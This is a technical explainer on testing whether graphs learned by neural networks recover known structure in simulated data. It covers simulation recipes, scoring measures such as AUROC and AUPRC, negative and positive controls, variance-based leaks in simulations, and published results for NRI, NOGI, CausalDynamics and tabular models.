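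With the strongest penalty, the seeds agreed almost perfectly on the springs, although the graphs were mostly wrong. For the neurons, the agreement was 0.75, although the AUPRC of 0.08 was only about twice the chance level. For the brain scans, the graph was fairly accurate but the agreement was moderate. This may be partly because the strongest 4 per cent of edges in a small network is very few. With 15 nodes it would be eight edges, and these could differ between two seeds even if all of them were true.

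Tie-breaking in the measure could account for part of the agreement on wrong graphs. A strong penalty can push most of the strengths to exactly zero. If fewer than 4 per cent of the edges have a strength above zero, the rest of the selection is filled with edges tied at zero, and a program that breaks ties by position in the matrix would choose the same pairs for every seed. The spring results fit this explanation, because the AUPRC varied between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.23) even though the selected edges were nearly the same. Counting only edges with a strength above zero would avoid the problem.

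Runs with different seeds can also produce the same wrong graph because they share the same data, loss and architecture. In the illustration with the free weight, a model that averages errors over sampled graphs has its lowest loss at an edge probability of 1, so well-trained runs would all end up there although the true probability is 0.75. Every run would also put an edge between two columns that share a hidden common cause. Repeating the training with a different loss or architecture can expose the first error, but finding the second requires measuring the hidden cause or running an experiment that changes one of the columns.

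## Building and scoring a test with a known graph

Researchers simulate data from a known graph to catch errors that every training run shares. They randomly generate a graph, then the relations along its edges, then rows of data that follow those relations. They train the model on the rows alone and compare the graph they extract from it with the original.

### Two recipes for tables

Dubbeldam and colleagues generate tables of ten features in two ways. For Gaussian data, they first give each of the 45 pairs an edge with probability 0.267, which makes 12 edges on average. They then need a covariance matrix that makes every pair without an edge conditionally independent. The zeros for those pairs have to go into its inverse, the precision matrix $K$, because for jointly normal features the partial correlation given all the others is

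$$\rho_{ij\cdot \text{rest}} = \frac{-K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}.$$

For the chain $x_0 - x_1 - x_2$ whose neighbours correlate at 0.8, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.64 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 4.56 & -2.22 \\ 0 & -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unlike the covariance matrix, which has no zeros, the precision matrix has zeros exactly where the graph has no edge. The G-Wishart distribution generates random precision matrices with this pattern for any graph $G$. Dubbeldam and colleagues draw a matrix from this distribution, invert it, and sample rows from the normal distribution with the resulting covariance.

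This recipe can leave some of the remaining entries of $K$ very close to zero. With 1,000 rows, an estimated partial correlation is typically off by about 0.03, so no method could reliably find an edge whose true partial correlation is 0.01. Even the best method may therefore be unable to get a perfect score.

The second recipe is a structural causal model, in which each feature is a function of its parents plus noise. It is a simpler version of the process that generated TabPFN's synthetic training tables. Dubbeldam and colleagues start with three root nodes and arrange the ten features in three layers below them. Each node points to each node in the next layer with probability 0.5. The roots get random normal values. For every other node, they pick a smooth function that suits its number of parents, such as $x_1^2/3$ for one parent or $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_1x_2$ for two. They normalise the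 function's output, add noise and cut off values beyond ±3. The table contains the ten features but not the roots.

These functions make the test harder for linear methods. If a parent's values are symmetric around zero, they are uncorrelated with their squares, so a method that detects only linear relations could miss an edge with the function $x_1^2/3$.

### Moralisation and marginalisation

The second recipe starts from a directed causal graph, but the learned graphs represent conditional dependence, so the causal graph must be converted to the matching undirected graph before scoring. Moralisation links all parents of a common child and drops the arrowheads. Marginalisation removes the nodes missing from the table and links the neighbours of each removed node to one another.

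Take four nodes: a hidden root $r$ and three recorded features, with the arrows $r \to a$, $r \to b$ and $c \to b$. Let

$$a = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,e_a, \qquad b = 0.6\,r + 0.6\,c + 0.53\,e_b,$$

where $r$, $c$ and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Moralisation links $r$ and $c$, the parents of $b$. The root $r$ now has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and removing it links all three.

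| Pair | Arrow in the causal graph | Edge in the undirected graph | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | no | yes | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| $b, c$ | yes | yes | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| $a, c$ | no | yes | 0 | −0.41 |

Of the three recorded pairs, only $b$ and $c$ have an arrow between them, but all three pairs are conditionally dependent. Against the raw causal graph, a model that found all three dependencies would have a precision of one third, while a model that found only the one between $b$ and $c$ would get a perfect score. If the claim is causal, the raw graph is the right standard, and an edge between $a$ and $c$ is an error.

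The order of the two steps matters in this example. Removing $r$ first adds an edge between its children $a$ and $b$, but leaves $c$ as the only parent of $b$, so moralisation does not link $a$ and $c$. Dubbeldam and colleagues state that the order is irrelevant when only root nodes are removed. But the same edge is lost in a layered graph like theirs if $c$ is the child of a second hidden root that also points to $b$, so it is safer to moralise first when reusing the recipe.

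For simulated time series, the equations often give the true graph directly. In the Rössler system, a well-known chaotic system,

$$\dot x = -y - z, \qquad \dot y = x + \alpha y, \qquad \dot z = \beta + zx - \gamma z,$$

In one small system, $x$ and $y$ affect each other, and so do $x$ and $z$, but $y$ and $z$ have no direct link. *CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) connects such systems into larger networks and provides more than 5,300 graphs with matching data. The root nodes follow chaotic systems or sine waves, and every other node adds up transformed signals from its parents. *CausalDynamics* can also delay some signals or leave a common cause out of the data. Its graphs show which variable drives which, so a method that claims to find those influences can be scored against them directly, without a moralised graph.

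### What the scores measure

Suppose a table has 100 features, which make 4,950 pairs, and 200 of them are true edges. A model finds 90 per cent of the true edges and also draws edges for 5 per cent of the 4,750 other pairs. Its graph then has 180 true edges (true positives, TP) and about 238 false ones (false positives, FP). It misses 20 true edges (false negatives, FN) and correctly leaves out 4,512 pairs (true negatives, TN).

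| Measure | Formula | This model | Random graph with 418 edges | Graph with no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pairs | 0.948 | 0.882 | 0.960 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.43 | 0.04 | undefined |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Structural Hamming distance | FP + FN | 258 | 584 | 200 |

The structural Hamming distance is the number of edges you have to add or delete to turn the learned graph into the true one. For directed graphs, reversing an arrow usually counts as one change.

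On both accuracy and structural Hamming distance, the graph with no edges scores better than the model that found 180 true ones. Accuracy depends mostly on non-edges, which make up 96 per cent of the pairs. The distance counts false and missed edges equally, and this model has many more false edges than missed ones. A biologist who plans to test edges in the laboratory needs to know the precision, which is 43 per cent here, so 57 per cent of her experiments would follow up a false edge.

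The same detection rates would give much higher precision on a small graph. With ten features and 12 true edges, a method that finds 90 per cent of the edges with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent has a precision of about 87 per cent. A method can therefore score well on a small test graph even though most of the edges it reports on a larger table would be wrong.

All these measures need a cut-off to turn the strengths in a learned matrix into edges. AUROC and AUPRC don't, because they evaluate how the strengths rank the pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher strength than a randomly chosen non-edge, with ties counting as half. If the two true edges of a chain have strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 and the non-edge has a strength of 0.6, AUROC is 0.5, because only one of the two true edges ranks above the non-edge.

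AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted at successively lower cut-offs. At every cut-off, a random ranking's precision is about equal to the share of pairs that are true edges. In the example with 100 features, chance AUPRC is $200/4{,}950 \approx 0.04$, whereas chance AUROC is always 0.5.

Suppose the model with 418 edges gives them all a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. Its AUROC is

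$$0.90 \times 0.95 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95) = 0.925,$$

and its AUPRC is about 0.40 if ties are broken at random. Both describe the same graph. AUROC is high because a true edge outranks the great majority of non-edges. AUPRC is much lower because 5 per cent of 4,750 non-edges is still more than all the true edges together.

Sun and colleagues found this gap between AUROC and AUPRC when they ranked pairs of simulated oscillators by mutual information, a measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear relations. In one network of 100 oscillators, the ranking had an AUROC of 0.90 but an AUPRC of 0.13. They explain that such rankings separate edges from non-edges on average but put many false positives near the top, the part of the list that people read.

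A score should cover only the pairs for which the model provides a value. FiGNN, one of the graph networks that Dubbeldam and colleagues tested, has no node for the target, so they filled the target's row and column with zeros. If the target has an average share of the edges, a perfect ranking of all the other pairs would have an AUROC of only about 0.82. An uninformative ranking would still have an AUROC of 0.5, so the zeros lower the highest possible AUROC but can't by themselves explain a score at chance level.

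### Negative controls

Random guessing can produce respectable precision and recall. In *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, Petersen (2024) took a true graph with five nodes and eight of the ten possible edges, then drew 1,000 random graphs with seven edges each. The random graphs had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75.

If edges fall at random, the number of correct ones follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls turn up when someone draws a handful from an urn. With $m_{\text{true}}$ true edges, $m_{\text{est}}$ estimated edges and $m_{\text{max}}$ possible pairs, the expected number is

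$$E[\text{TP}] = \frac{m_{\text{est}}\, m_{\text{true}}}{m_{\text{max}}}.$$

The expected precision of a random guess is the expected number of correct edges divided by $m_{\text{est}}$, which equals the density of the true graph. Its expected recall is the same number divided by $m_{\text{true}}$, which equals the density of the guessed graph. Drawing more edges therefore raises expected recall and F1 without lowering expected precision.

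Petersen objects that researchers usually compare a new algorithm only with older ones. She likens this to comparing two fertilisers without an untreated plot, since one may do better than the other even if neither works. Random guessing serves as the negative control for algorithms, as the untreated plot does for fertilisers.

Her formula also provides an exact test, which she applied to records of 3,145 Danish men. An algorithm had drawn a graph with 30 edges among 22 features, and two experts had drawn another 30-edge graph from published research. The two graphs shared 10 edges, while random placement would give 3.9 on average. The probability of at least 10 matches by chance is 0.002. So the algorithm did better than guessing, but 20 of its 30 edges were not in the experts' graph.

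This test is very easy to pass when the graph is large. In the example with 100 features, a random graph with 418 edges would contain about 17 true ones, with a standard deviation of about 4. If 30 of a model's 418 edges were true, its result would be more than three standard deviations above chance, even though 93 per cent of its edges would be false.

Random graphs also spread their edges evenly, while many learned graphs have hubs. A stricter control keeps the shape of the learned graph and shuffles the feature names among its nodes. The expected number of matches stays the same, but the actual number varies more between shuffles, because a shuffle that puts one hub in the right place matches many edges at once. A result that looks significant against random graphs may therefore not be significant against this control.

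For measures without a simple formula, Petersen recommends drawing a random graph for each simulated dataset and scoring it the same way as the algorithm's graph. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses a version of this control in which each random graph has exactly as many edges as the estimated one. It reports how often the random graph's structural Hamming distance is at least as good as the estimated graph's. Matching the number of edges prevents a method from beating the random graphs just by drawing few edges. But the model with 418 edges would beat a random graph, with a distance of 258 against 584, and still do worse than a graph with no edges. Anyone who reports this distance should therefore also report it for the empty graph.

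### Untrained models and shuffled data

A learned graph can beat a random one even when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In the example with 100 features, the same mistake would produce about 238 false edges among the 4,750 non-edges if each pair were tested at the 5 per cent level.

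Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve every such problem. The paper describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with entirely random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states could predict to some extent whether a review was positive. Random weights still pass on information about the input, so a result can be well above chance but no better than one from an untrained network. The proper comparison is therefore the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights.

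Whether an untrained model adds anything as a control for a feature graph depends on how the model produces the graph. An untrained NRI encoder scores pairs from their trajectories, so if connected particles move in similar ways, even random weights can give connected pairs systematically different scores from unconnected ones. In the model by Sun and colleagues, the matrix starts as random numbers unrelated to the data, so the untrained version is another random graph.

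Another control is to train the model on shuffled data. Shuffling each column separately keeps its distribution but destroys its relations with the others. If the model still produces a graph that resembles the true one, the resemblance must come from luck, the architecture or the distributions of single columns. For time series, shifting each series by a random amount of time is better than shuffling its values, because shifting keeps most of the pattern within the series.

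*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such comparisons don't need many repetitions. If the real result beats all $B$ control runs, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is already below 0.05 with 20 runs. Running an untrained network 20 times takes almost no compute, but shuffled data take more because the model has to be retrained on each shuffled table. The paper also calls passing these tests "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can beat a random network equally well.

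### Simple baselines and positive controls

A model that beats all these controls may still have found only what a correlation table would show. In the chain, neighbours correlate more strongly than the ends, so ranking pairs by correlation gives a perfect AUROC. The same score from a deep model would not show that it can separate direct from indirect relations. Sun and colleagues use both mutual information and partial correlation as baselines. Partial correlation is the more demanding comparison for Gaussian tables.

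A model may score poorly because the table has too few rows or too much noise for any method to find the graph. A positive control, which is a method known to work on this kind of data, can help check for this. Dubbeldam and colleagues use BDgraph, a statistical method that estimates conditional-independence graphs. If BDgraph recovers the graph from the same rows, a model's failure isn't due to missing information. BDgraph captures only linear relations, so its failure on the nonlinear tables would be much weaker evidence that the information is missing.

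A supervised network gives a rough upper limit on how well the graph can be recovered from the data. The researcher trains it on many simulated datasets with the true graphs as labels, then tests it on new ones. If it does well where the unsupervised model fails, the data contain enough information to recover the graph, and the problem is in how the unsupervised model trains or how people read its graph. Dubbeldam and colleagues also retrain each model with all but the true edges blocked. If this improves the predictions, the training loss favours the true graph, even if the model fails to find it on its own.

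| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random graph with the same number of edges | The score is luck or comes from drawing many edges |
| Graph with no edges | Accuracy or structural Hamming distance is good only because true edges are rare |
| Plain correlation | The model adds nothing to a simple similarity score |
| Untrained model | The architecture produces the graph without training |
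| Shuffled data | The graph comes from single columns or the training set-up |
| Method known to work on the data | The data contain too little information |
| Supervised network | The data contain too little information for a network to find the graph |

The first five rule something out when the model clearly beats them. The last two do so when the control itself scores well.

### When simulated data give the answer away

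Supervised networks and other methods can score well by learning quirks of the simulator that real data lack. In a competition on climate data, the size of the regression coefficients happened to show which causal links existed, and ordinary regression on the raw data beat algorithms designed for causal discovery. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) cites this case and describes a more common quirk, which reveals the direction of the arrows.

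Let $A$ cause $B$, with $B = wA + N_B$ and independent noise $N_B$. Then

$$\text{Var}(B) = w^2\,\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(N_B),$$

so $B$ has the larger variance whenever $|w|$ is at least 1, and often when it is smaller. A method that chooses the direction with the lower total squared error compares $\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B \mid A)$ with $\text{Var}(B) + \text{Var}(A \mid B)$. This amounts to choosing the feature with the smaller variance as the cause. With $w = 1$ and a variance of 1 for both $A$ and the noise, the result depends on the units:

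| | Var(A) | Var(B) | Error for A → B | Error for B → A | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | A → B |
| A in units ten times smaller | 100 | 2 | 101 | 52 | B → A |

Recording $A$ in millimetres instead of centimetres reverses the arrow, although nothing about the cause has changed.

In larger graphs, each node accumulates variance from all its ancestors, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. Common simulations strengthen this tendency by drawing weights from −2 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 2, so two thirds of them have an absolute value above 1. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths whose last node has a larger variance than their first, with 0.5 as chance level. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations and more than 0.71 in common nonlinear ones, but only 0.57 in a real dataset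 on protein signalling.

They built a deliberately simple method called sortnregress to test how well a method could do using only this pattern. It sorts the features by variance, then regresses each on those before it and keeps the useful predictors as its parents. On raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that learn a directed graph by gradient descent. The researchers then rescaled every feature to variance 1. The methods based on squared error did far worse, and sortnregress did no better than if it had ordered the features at random. One version of GOLEM improved but still didn't recover the true graph.

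Rescaling is therefore an easy way to test for this problem. If a method's score collapses on rescaled data, the method was relying on the units, which may be arbitrary in a real table. Kaiser and Sipos independently reported the same drop for NOTEARS in 2021. In a later benchmark, Herdeanu and colleagues treat varsortability as an artefact of simulation and offer standardised versions of their data.

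But rescaling a finished dataset doesn't remove every clue. Take a chain $x_1 \to x_2 \to x_3 \to x_4$ in which every weight and every noise variance is 1. The variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are

$$\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71, \qquad \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82, \qquad \sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.87.$$

Rescaling the variables doesn't change their correlations, so these still rise along the causal direction. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this pattern can guess the direction of such chains better than chance, even though a chain and its reverse imply the same conditional independences.

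Normalising during the simulation works better. The second recipe of Dubbeldam and colleagues normalises the output of each feature's function before adding noise, so variance can't build up from layer to layer and noise makes up the same share of every feature. Neither variances nor steadily rising correlations should then reveal the order of the layers.

Undirected graphs can have a similar leak. If features with many neighbours have larger variances, a method could find some edges just by linking the features that vary most. A simple check is to score each pair by the product of its two variances and calculate the AUROC. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, the column scales reveal part of the graph, and the researcher should rescale the data before testing any model.

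## What tests with known graphs have found

In simulations of moving objects, NRI can recover nearly the whole graph. Kipf and colleagues trained it on 50,000 examples each of particles joined by springs, charged particles that attract or repel each other, and oscillators that influence each other's rhythm. They compared the edges it inferred for 10,000 new examples with the true edges. The table gives the percentage of pairs of objects that each method classified correctly, first for five objects and then for ten.

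| Method | Springs | Charges | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trajectories | 52.4 / 50.4 | 55.8 / 51.4 | 62.8 / 59.3 |
| NRI | 99.9 / 98.4 | 82.1 / 70.8 | 96.0 / 75.7 |
| NRI's encoder trained on the true edges | 99.9 / 98.8 | 95.0 / 94.6 | 99.7 / 97.1 |

The two edge types are equally common in every system, so guessing is right half the time. For springs and charges, correlation did little better, even though Kipf and colleagues used true graphs to choose its cut-off. NRI inferred edges without using true graphs, so its result for springs is impressive.

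The supervised encoder in the bottom row gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. With ten oscillators, it misclassified about one of the 45 pairs, while NRI misclassified about 11. The trajectories therefore contained enough information to recover nearly all of the graph, but NRI's own training didn't extract it.

Kipf and colleagues also tested the spring-trained model on five particles that didn't interact. It correctly classified 98.4 per cent of the pairs as unconnected, although half the pairs in its training data had springs. The encoder therefore wasn't simply reproducing the share of edges it saw in training. In another test, they added a weaker spring as a third edge type, and NRI trained on the new data identified the correct type for 99.2 per cent of pairs.

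Some of the test conditions were easier than those in real data. For example, NRI received each oscillator's natural frequency as an input, which someone studying a real system may not know. Real graphs are also often much sparser. NRI's overall error rate for ten oscillators was 24.3 per cent. If a model misclassified both edges and non-edges at that rate in a network where 4 per cent of pairs have an edge, only about 11 per cent of the edges it reported would be real.

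### Good predictions from wrong graphs

NRI got about one edge in five wrong for charged particles, but its predictions were close to those of a decoder that had the true graph. Its squared error was 1 per cent higher over one time step, 6 per cent higher over ten and 24 per cent higher over 20, so the wrong edges did more harm as the predictions got longer.

Distant charges barely affect each other, because the force at five times the distance is 4 per cent as strong. A spring pulls harder as its ends move apart, so missing a spring causes a much larger prediction error than missing the force between distant charges. This probably helps explain why NRI recovered springs so much better than charges.

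Comparing different systems shows how little the prediction error reveals about the graph:

| System, five objects | Edges correct | Squared error over 20 steps, relative to a decoder with the true graph |
|---|---|---|
| Springs | 99.9% | 3.0 times |
| Oscillators | 96.0% | 1.5 times |
| Charges | 82.1% | 1.2 times |

The system with the worst graph had the smallest relative loss in accuracy. Both errors for springs were tiny, so small flaws in the decoder could make their ratio large.

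A model without a graph can predict better over short periods than one with the true graph. For the oscillators, a recurrent network that processed all the trajectories together had a one-step squared error about 39 times lower than that of the decoder with the true graph. Choosing by one-step error would therefore have selected the recurrent network, although its error over 20 steps was more than twice the decoder's.

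Having the correct equations doesn't guarantee a correct graph. Kipf and colleagues replaced NRI's decoder with the simulator that had produced the data. The encoder still recovered 99.8 per cent of the edges for five particles with springs, but for charges its accuracy fell from 82.1 to 59.6 per cent. The simulator capped the force between charges that came very close together. When the cap applied, small changes to the predicted edges didn't change the simulated force, so training often had no signal for improving them.

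One reason the skeleton predicted the walking recordings poorly may be that NRI's decoder passes messages once per time step. Information about one hand would take many steps to reach the other along the skeleton, while a learned edge can carry it there directly. The skeleton correctly shows which parts of the body are attached, but a graph with shortcuts between unattached parts can predict better. How well a graph predicts is therefore a poor test of whether it matches the physical connections.

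### From ten nodes to a hundred

Sun and colleagues tested newer methods on networks of 10 and 100 nodes. Their own model, NOGI, had the best or joint best result in 30 of 32 comparisons. NOGI learns one matrix of edge strengths for the whole dataset and predicts how every node changes in continuous time. Two of its competitors, NGM and SCOTCH, also work in continuous time, while AIDD predicts in separate steps.

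The table gives AUROC and AUPRC for random graphs of 100 nodes. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC and about 0.04 for AUPRC.

| Method | Springs | Oscillators | Gene regulation | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.86 / 0.24 | 0.91 / 0.38 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.04 |
| Partial correlation | 0.81 / 0.12 | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.69 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.07 |
| AIDD | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.74 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.18 |
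| NGM | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.57 / 0.10 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.06 |
| SCOTCH | 0.49 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.14 |
| NOGI | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Partial correlation has a respectable AUROC of 0.81 for springs, but its AUPRC is 0.12, so most lists drawn from its ranking would contain more false edges than true ones. NGM has a similar gap on springs in a second kind of random graph, with an AUROC of 0.95 and an AUPRC of 0.44.

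Several methods did well on graphs with ten nodes and failed on graphs with 100. For springs, NGM's AUPRC fell from 1.00 to 0.11, and SCOTCH's fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Chance level also fell, from about 0.10 to 0.04, but that accounts for little of the drop. The number of possible directed edges grew from 90 to 9,900, while the recording length stayed the same.

More nodes don't always make the problem harder. AIDD's AUPRC for oscillators rose from 0.39 on 10 nodes to 0.74 on 100. This may be because models of this kind use the same function for every interaction, so a larger network provides more examples to learn it from.

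NOGI's perfect scores need independent confirmation, because researchers usually know their own model better than its competitors. Sun and colleagues also set NOGI's sparsity penalty separately for each system, but this probably didn't matter much, because choosing the penalty by agreement between seeds gave similar scores. Their results on Netsim, an older set of simulated brain scans made by other researchers, are more reassuring. Sun and colleagues used a single penalty for all 27 simulations with a fixed graph, and NOGI's AUPRC averaged 0.90, against about 0.56 for SCOTCH.

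A small amount of noise undid some of the success. When Sun and colleagues added noise with a thousandth of the signal's variance to the neuron data, none of the three methods they tested, including NOGI, could recover the graph. For springs, NOGI still had an AUPRC of 0.84 when the noise had almost a third of the signal's variance. The methods probably failed on neurons because the models learn from changes over very short time steps. These changes can be smaller than noise that would be barely visible in a plot of the whole recording.

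### The same model under different conditions

NRI did much worse in this comparison than in its original tests. With ten particles joined by springs, its AUROC was 0.80 and its AUPRC 0.61. With ten oscillators, they were 0.56 and 0.16. These measures aren't directly comparable with the accuracy Kipf and colleagues reported, which was 98.4 per cent for springs, but the contrast is large.

According to Sun and colleagues, NRI scored low because it infers a separate graph for each trajectory, whereas in their data all trajectories of a system come from the same graph. In the original tests, the encoder was trained on tens of thousands of different graphs and could learn how motion differs between connected and unconnected pairs. With one graph, the correct answer for each pair never changes, so the encoder has much less opportunity to learn this difference.

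The graphs were also sparser, with edges between about one pair of nodes in ten instead of one in two, and the oscillator data no longer included the natural frequencies. Sun and colleagues didn't test these changes one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They also left NRI out of the tests with 100 nodes because its encoder compares every pair, which they judged too computationally demanding.

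### Chaotic systems

Herdeanu and colleagues tested seven methods developed by others on *CausalDynamics*, their benchmark of chaotic systems. None came close to recovering the graphs. On networks of ten coupled systems, the best was TSCI, which reconstructs the geometry of each system's motion, with an AUROC of 0.69 and an AUPRC of 0.36. When an unmeasured common cause was present, its scores fell to 0.49 and 0.18.

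The two neural methods, NGC and CUTS+, had an AUROC of 0.50 or 0.51 in every experiment with coupled systems. A method that returned an empty or a complete graph each time, perhaps because of a badly chosen penalty, would also get such constant scores. Herdeanu and colleagues searched for good settings for most of the methods and note that methods needing little tuning did better.

The way the benchmark couples its systems may also explain part of the failure. Without a delay, a node $b$ with a single parent $a$ follows

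$$x_b(t) = W x_a(t) + c.$$

If the matrix $W$ can be inverted, $b$'s own past contains all the information in $a$'s past. NGC and CUTS+ look for Granger causality, so they draw an edge from $a$ to $b$ when $a$'s past improves the prediction of $b$. In this case $a$'s past can't improve the prediction, so such a method could miss the edge however well it was trained. Each node in NOGI's test systems has its own dynamics as well as influences from its neighbours, which avoids this problem.

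Some of the benchmark's scores look better than they are. In the simulated climate data, several methods had an AUPRC of 0.81 but an AUROC of only 0.50. Roughly 80 per cent of the pairs in these graphs must have an edge, so random guessing would also get an AUPRC of about 0.81. AUPRC is therefore misleading on dense graphs like these, while Herdeanu and colleagues warn that AUROC can be deceptively high on sparse ones.

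### Tables with ten columns

The most direct test of graphs learned from tables gave a discouraging result. Dubbeldam and colleagues trained three graph neural networks (FiGNN, INCE and T2G-Former) and one transformer (FT-Transformer) to predict a target column from nine others. They used three Gaussian datasets and three produced by nonlinear causal models, and tuned each model's settings for predictive accuracy. These are the AUROCs for the learned graphs after training on 4,000 rows:

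| Dataset | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Causal 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Causal 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Causal 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The four models average close to 0.5 across the datasets. BDgraph, the statistical method used as a positive control, recovered the Gaussian graphs almost perfectly, so those rows contained enough information to recover them. The comparison favours BDgraph, because the Gaussian data satisfy its assumptions exactly and Mohammadi, one of the researchers, is also one of its developers, but this is acceptable for a positive control.

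Poor predictions didn't cause the models' failure. On the first Gaussian dataset, FT-Transformer explained 79.8 per cent of the target's variance and BDgraph 79.9 per cent, but FT-Transformer's graph was at chance level while BDgraph's was almost perfect. On the first causal dataset, FT-Transformer explained 72 per cent and BDgraph only 29 per cent.

Dubbeldam and colleagues also report that the scores stayed near chance with up to 100,000 rows. This supports their view that a lack of data wasn't the problem. But the evidence comes from only two of the six datasets, and they used default settings to save computing time.

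FT-Transformer's 0.71 on the first causal dataset could be due to chance, even though it scored between 0.71 and 0.75 there for every number of rows in the main experiment, higher than BDgraph. On the second causal dataset it consistently scored below 0.4, which means it ranked non-edges above true edges more often than not. With 12 edges among 45 pairs, the AUROC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.10. Retraining on the same dataset doesn't average out this variation if the model keeps producing much the same ranking. Across 24 combinations of six graphs and four models, a few scores would be far from 0.5 even if the rankings were unrelated to the true graphs.

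### Why most of the edges didn't matter to the task

A model that predicts one column has little reason to learn how the other columns relate to each other. For Gaussian data with mean zero, the best prediction of a target $y$ from the inputs $x_j$ is

$$\hat y = -\sum_j \frac{K_{yj}}{K_{yy}}\, x_j,$$

where $K$ is the precision matrix. Only the target's row of $K$ appears in the formula. In the chain $x_0 - x_1 - x_2$ with neighbours correlated at 0.8, predicting $x_2$ requires $K_{21} = -2.22$ and $K_{22} = 2.78$, which give $\hat x_2 = 0.8\,x_1$. The edge between $x_0$ and $x_1$ is real, but a model could have any value for it and still make the best possible prediction.

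The same freedom applies to all 36 pairs of inputs in a ten-column table. But Dubbeldam and colleagues report one AUROC for all 45 pairs of columns and don't score the target's edges separately, so it is unclear whether the models at least learned which inputs are directly related to the target.

Even perfect knowledge of the target's edges would barely show in the overall score. The learned matrix has 90 entries off the diagonal, and nine of them are the weights that the target places on the inputs. Suppose these nine were perfect, with true edges above every other entry and non-edges below, while the remaining 81 were random. If the target had an average share of the edges, the AUROC would be

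$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5) \approx 0.60.$$

A model that had learned only the target's edges could easily score 0.55 if the weights in the target's row were less extreme. T2G-Former's average over the six datasets is also 0.55. This could be luck, or T2G-Former may have learned only the target's edges. Reporting the target's row separately would show which.

FiGNN often scored around 0.4, perhaps because zeros fill the target's missing row and column. If the target has more edges than the average node, these zeros put many true edges at the bottom of the ranking, so an otherwise uninformative graph scores below 0.5.

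Averaging attention over heads and layers could also have hidden a good map in one head. But the best map found by searching through all the heads may score well by chance. A transformer with three layers and eight heads per layer has 24 maps, and if they were all random and independent, the best would typically have an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.69 on a graph of this size. A fair search would choose the head on some datasets and test it on others.

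The experiment gives good reason not to read these models' matrices as graphs of the data. It doesn't establish Dubbeldam and colleagues' broader conclusion that attention and message passing don't work as intended on tables, because they never trained the models on a task that required the other edges. A useful follow-up would keep the same architectures and Gaussian tables but train the models to predict each column in turn from the rest. Every edge would then matter to some prediction, so a score that stayed near 0.5 would be much stronger evidence against the architectures.

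For the same reason, the result doesn't apply directly to generative models such as SAG-VAE and GOGGLE, which must reproduce the relations among all the columns. The evidence on those models is limited to Wang and colleagues' own small tests of SAG-VAE and the hypothesis in *TabStruct* about GOGGLE's matrix. Neither is a test on tables like those Dubbeldam and colleagues used.

### Conditions for recovering the graph

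Time series make it easier to learn which feature influences which, but static rows can be enough to find an undirected graph, as BDgraph's scores on the Gaussian tables show. Time series also tend to come with a more suitable training task. NRI and NOGI predict the next state of every node, so a missing edge anywhere can increase the loss, whereas the table models of Dubbeldam and colleagues predict one column.

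Predicting every node isn't enough to recover the true graph, though. MTGNN also predicts every node, but its graphs were near chance in all four of Sun and colleagues' systems. They attribute this to MTGNN having no mechanism that ties its graph to the actual interactions, as NOGI's edge strengths do.

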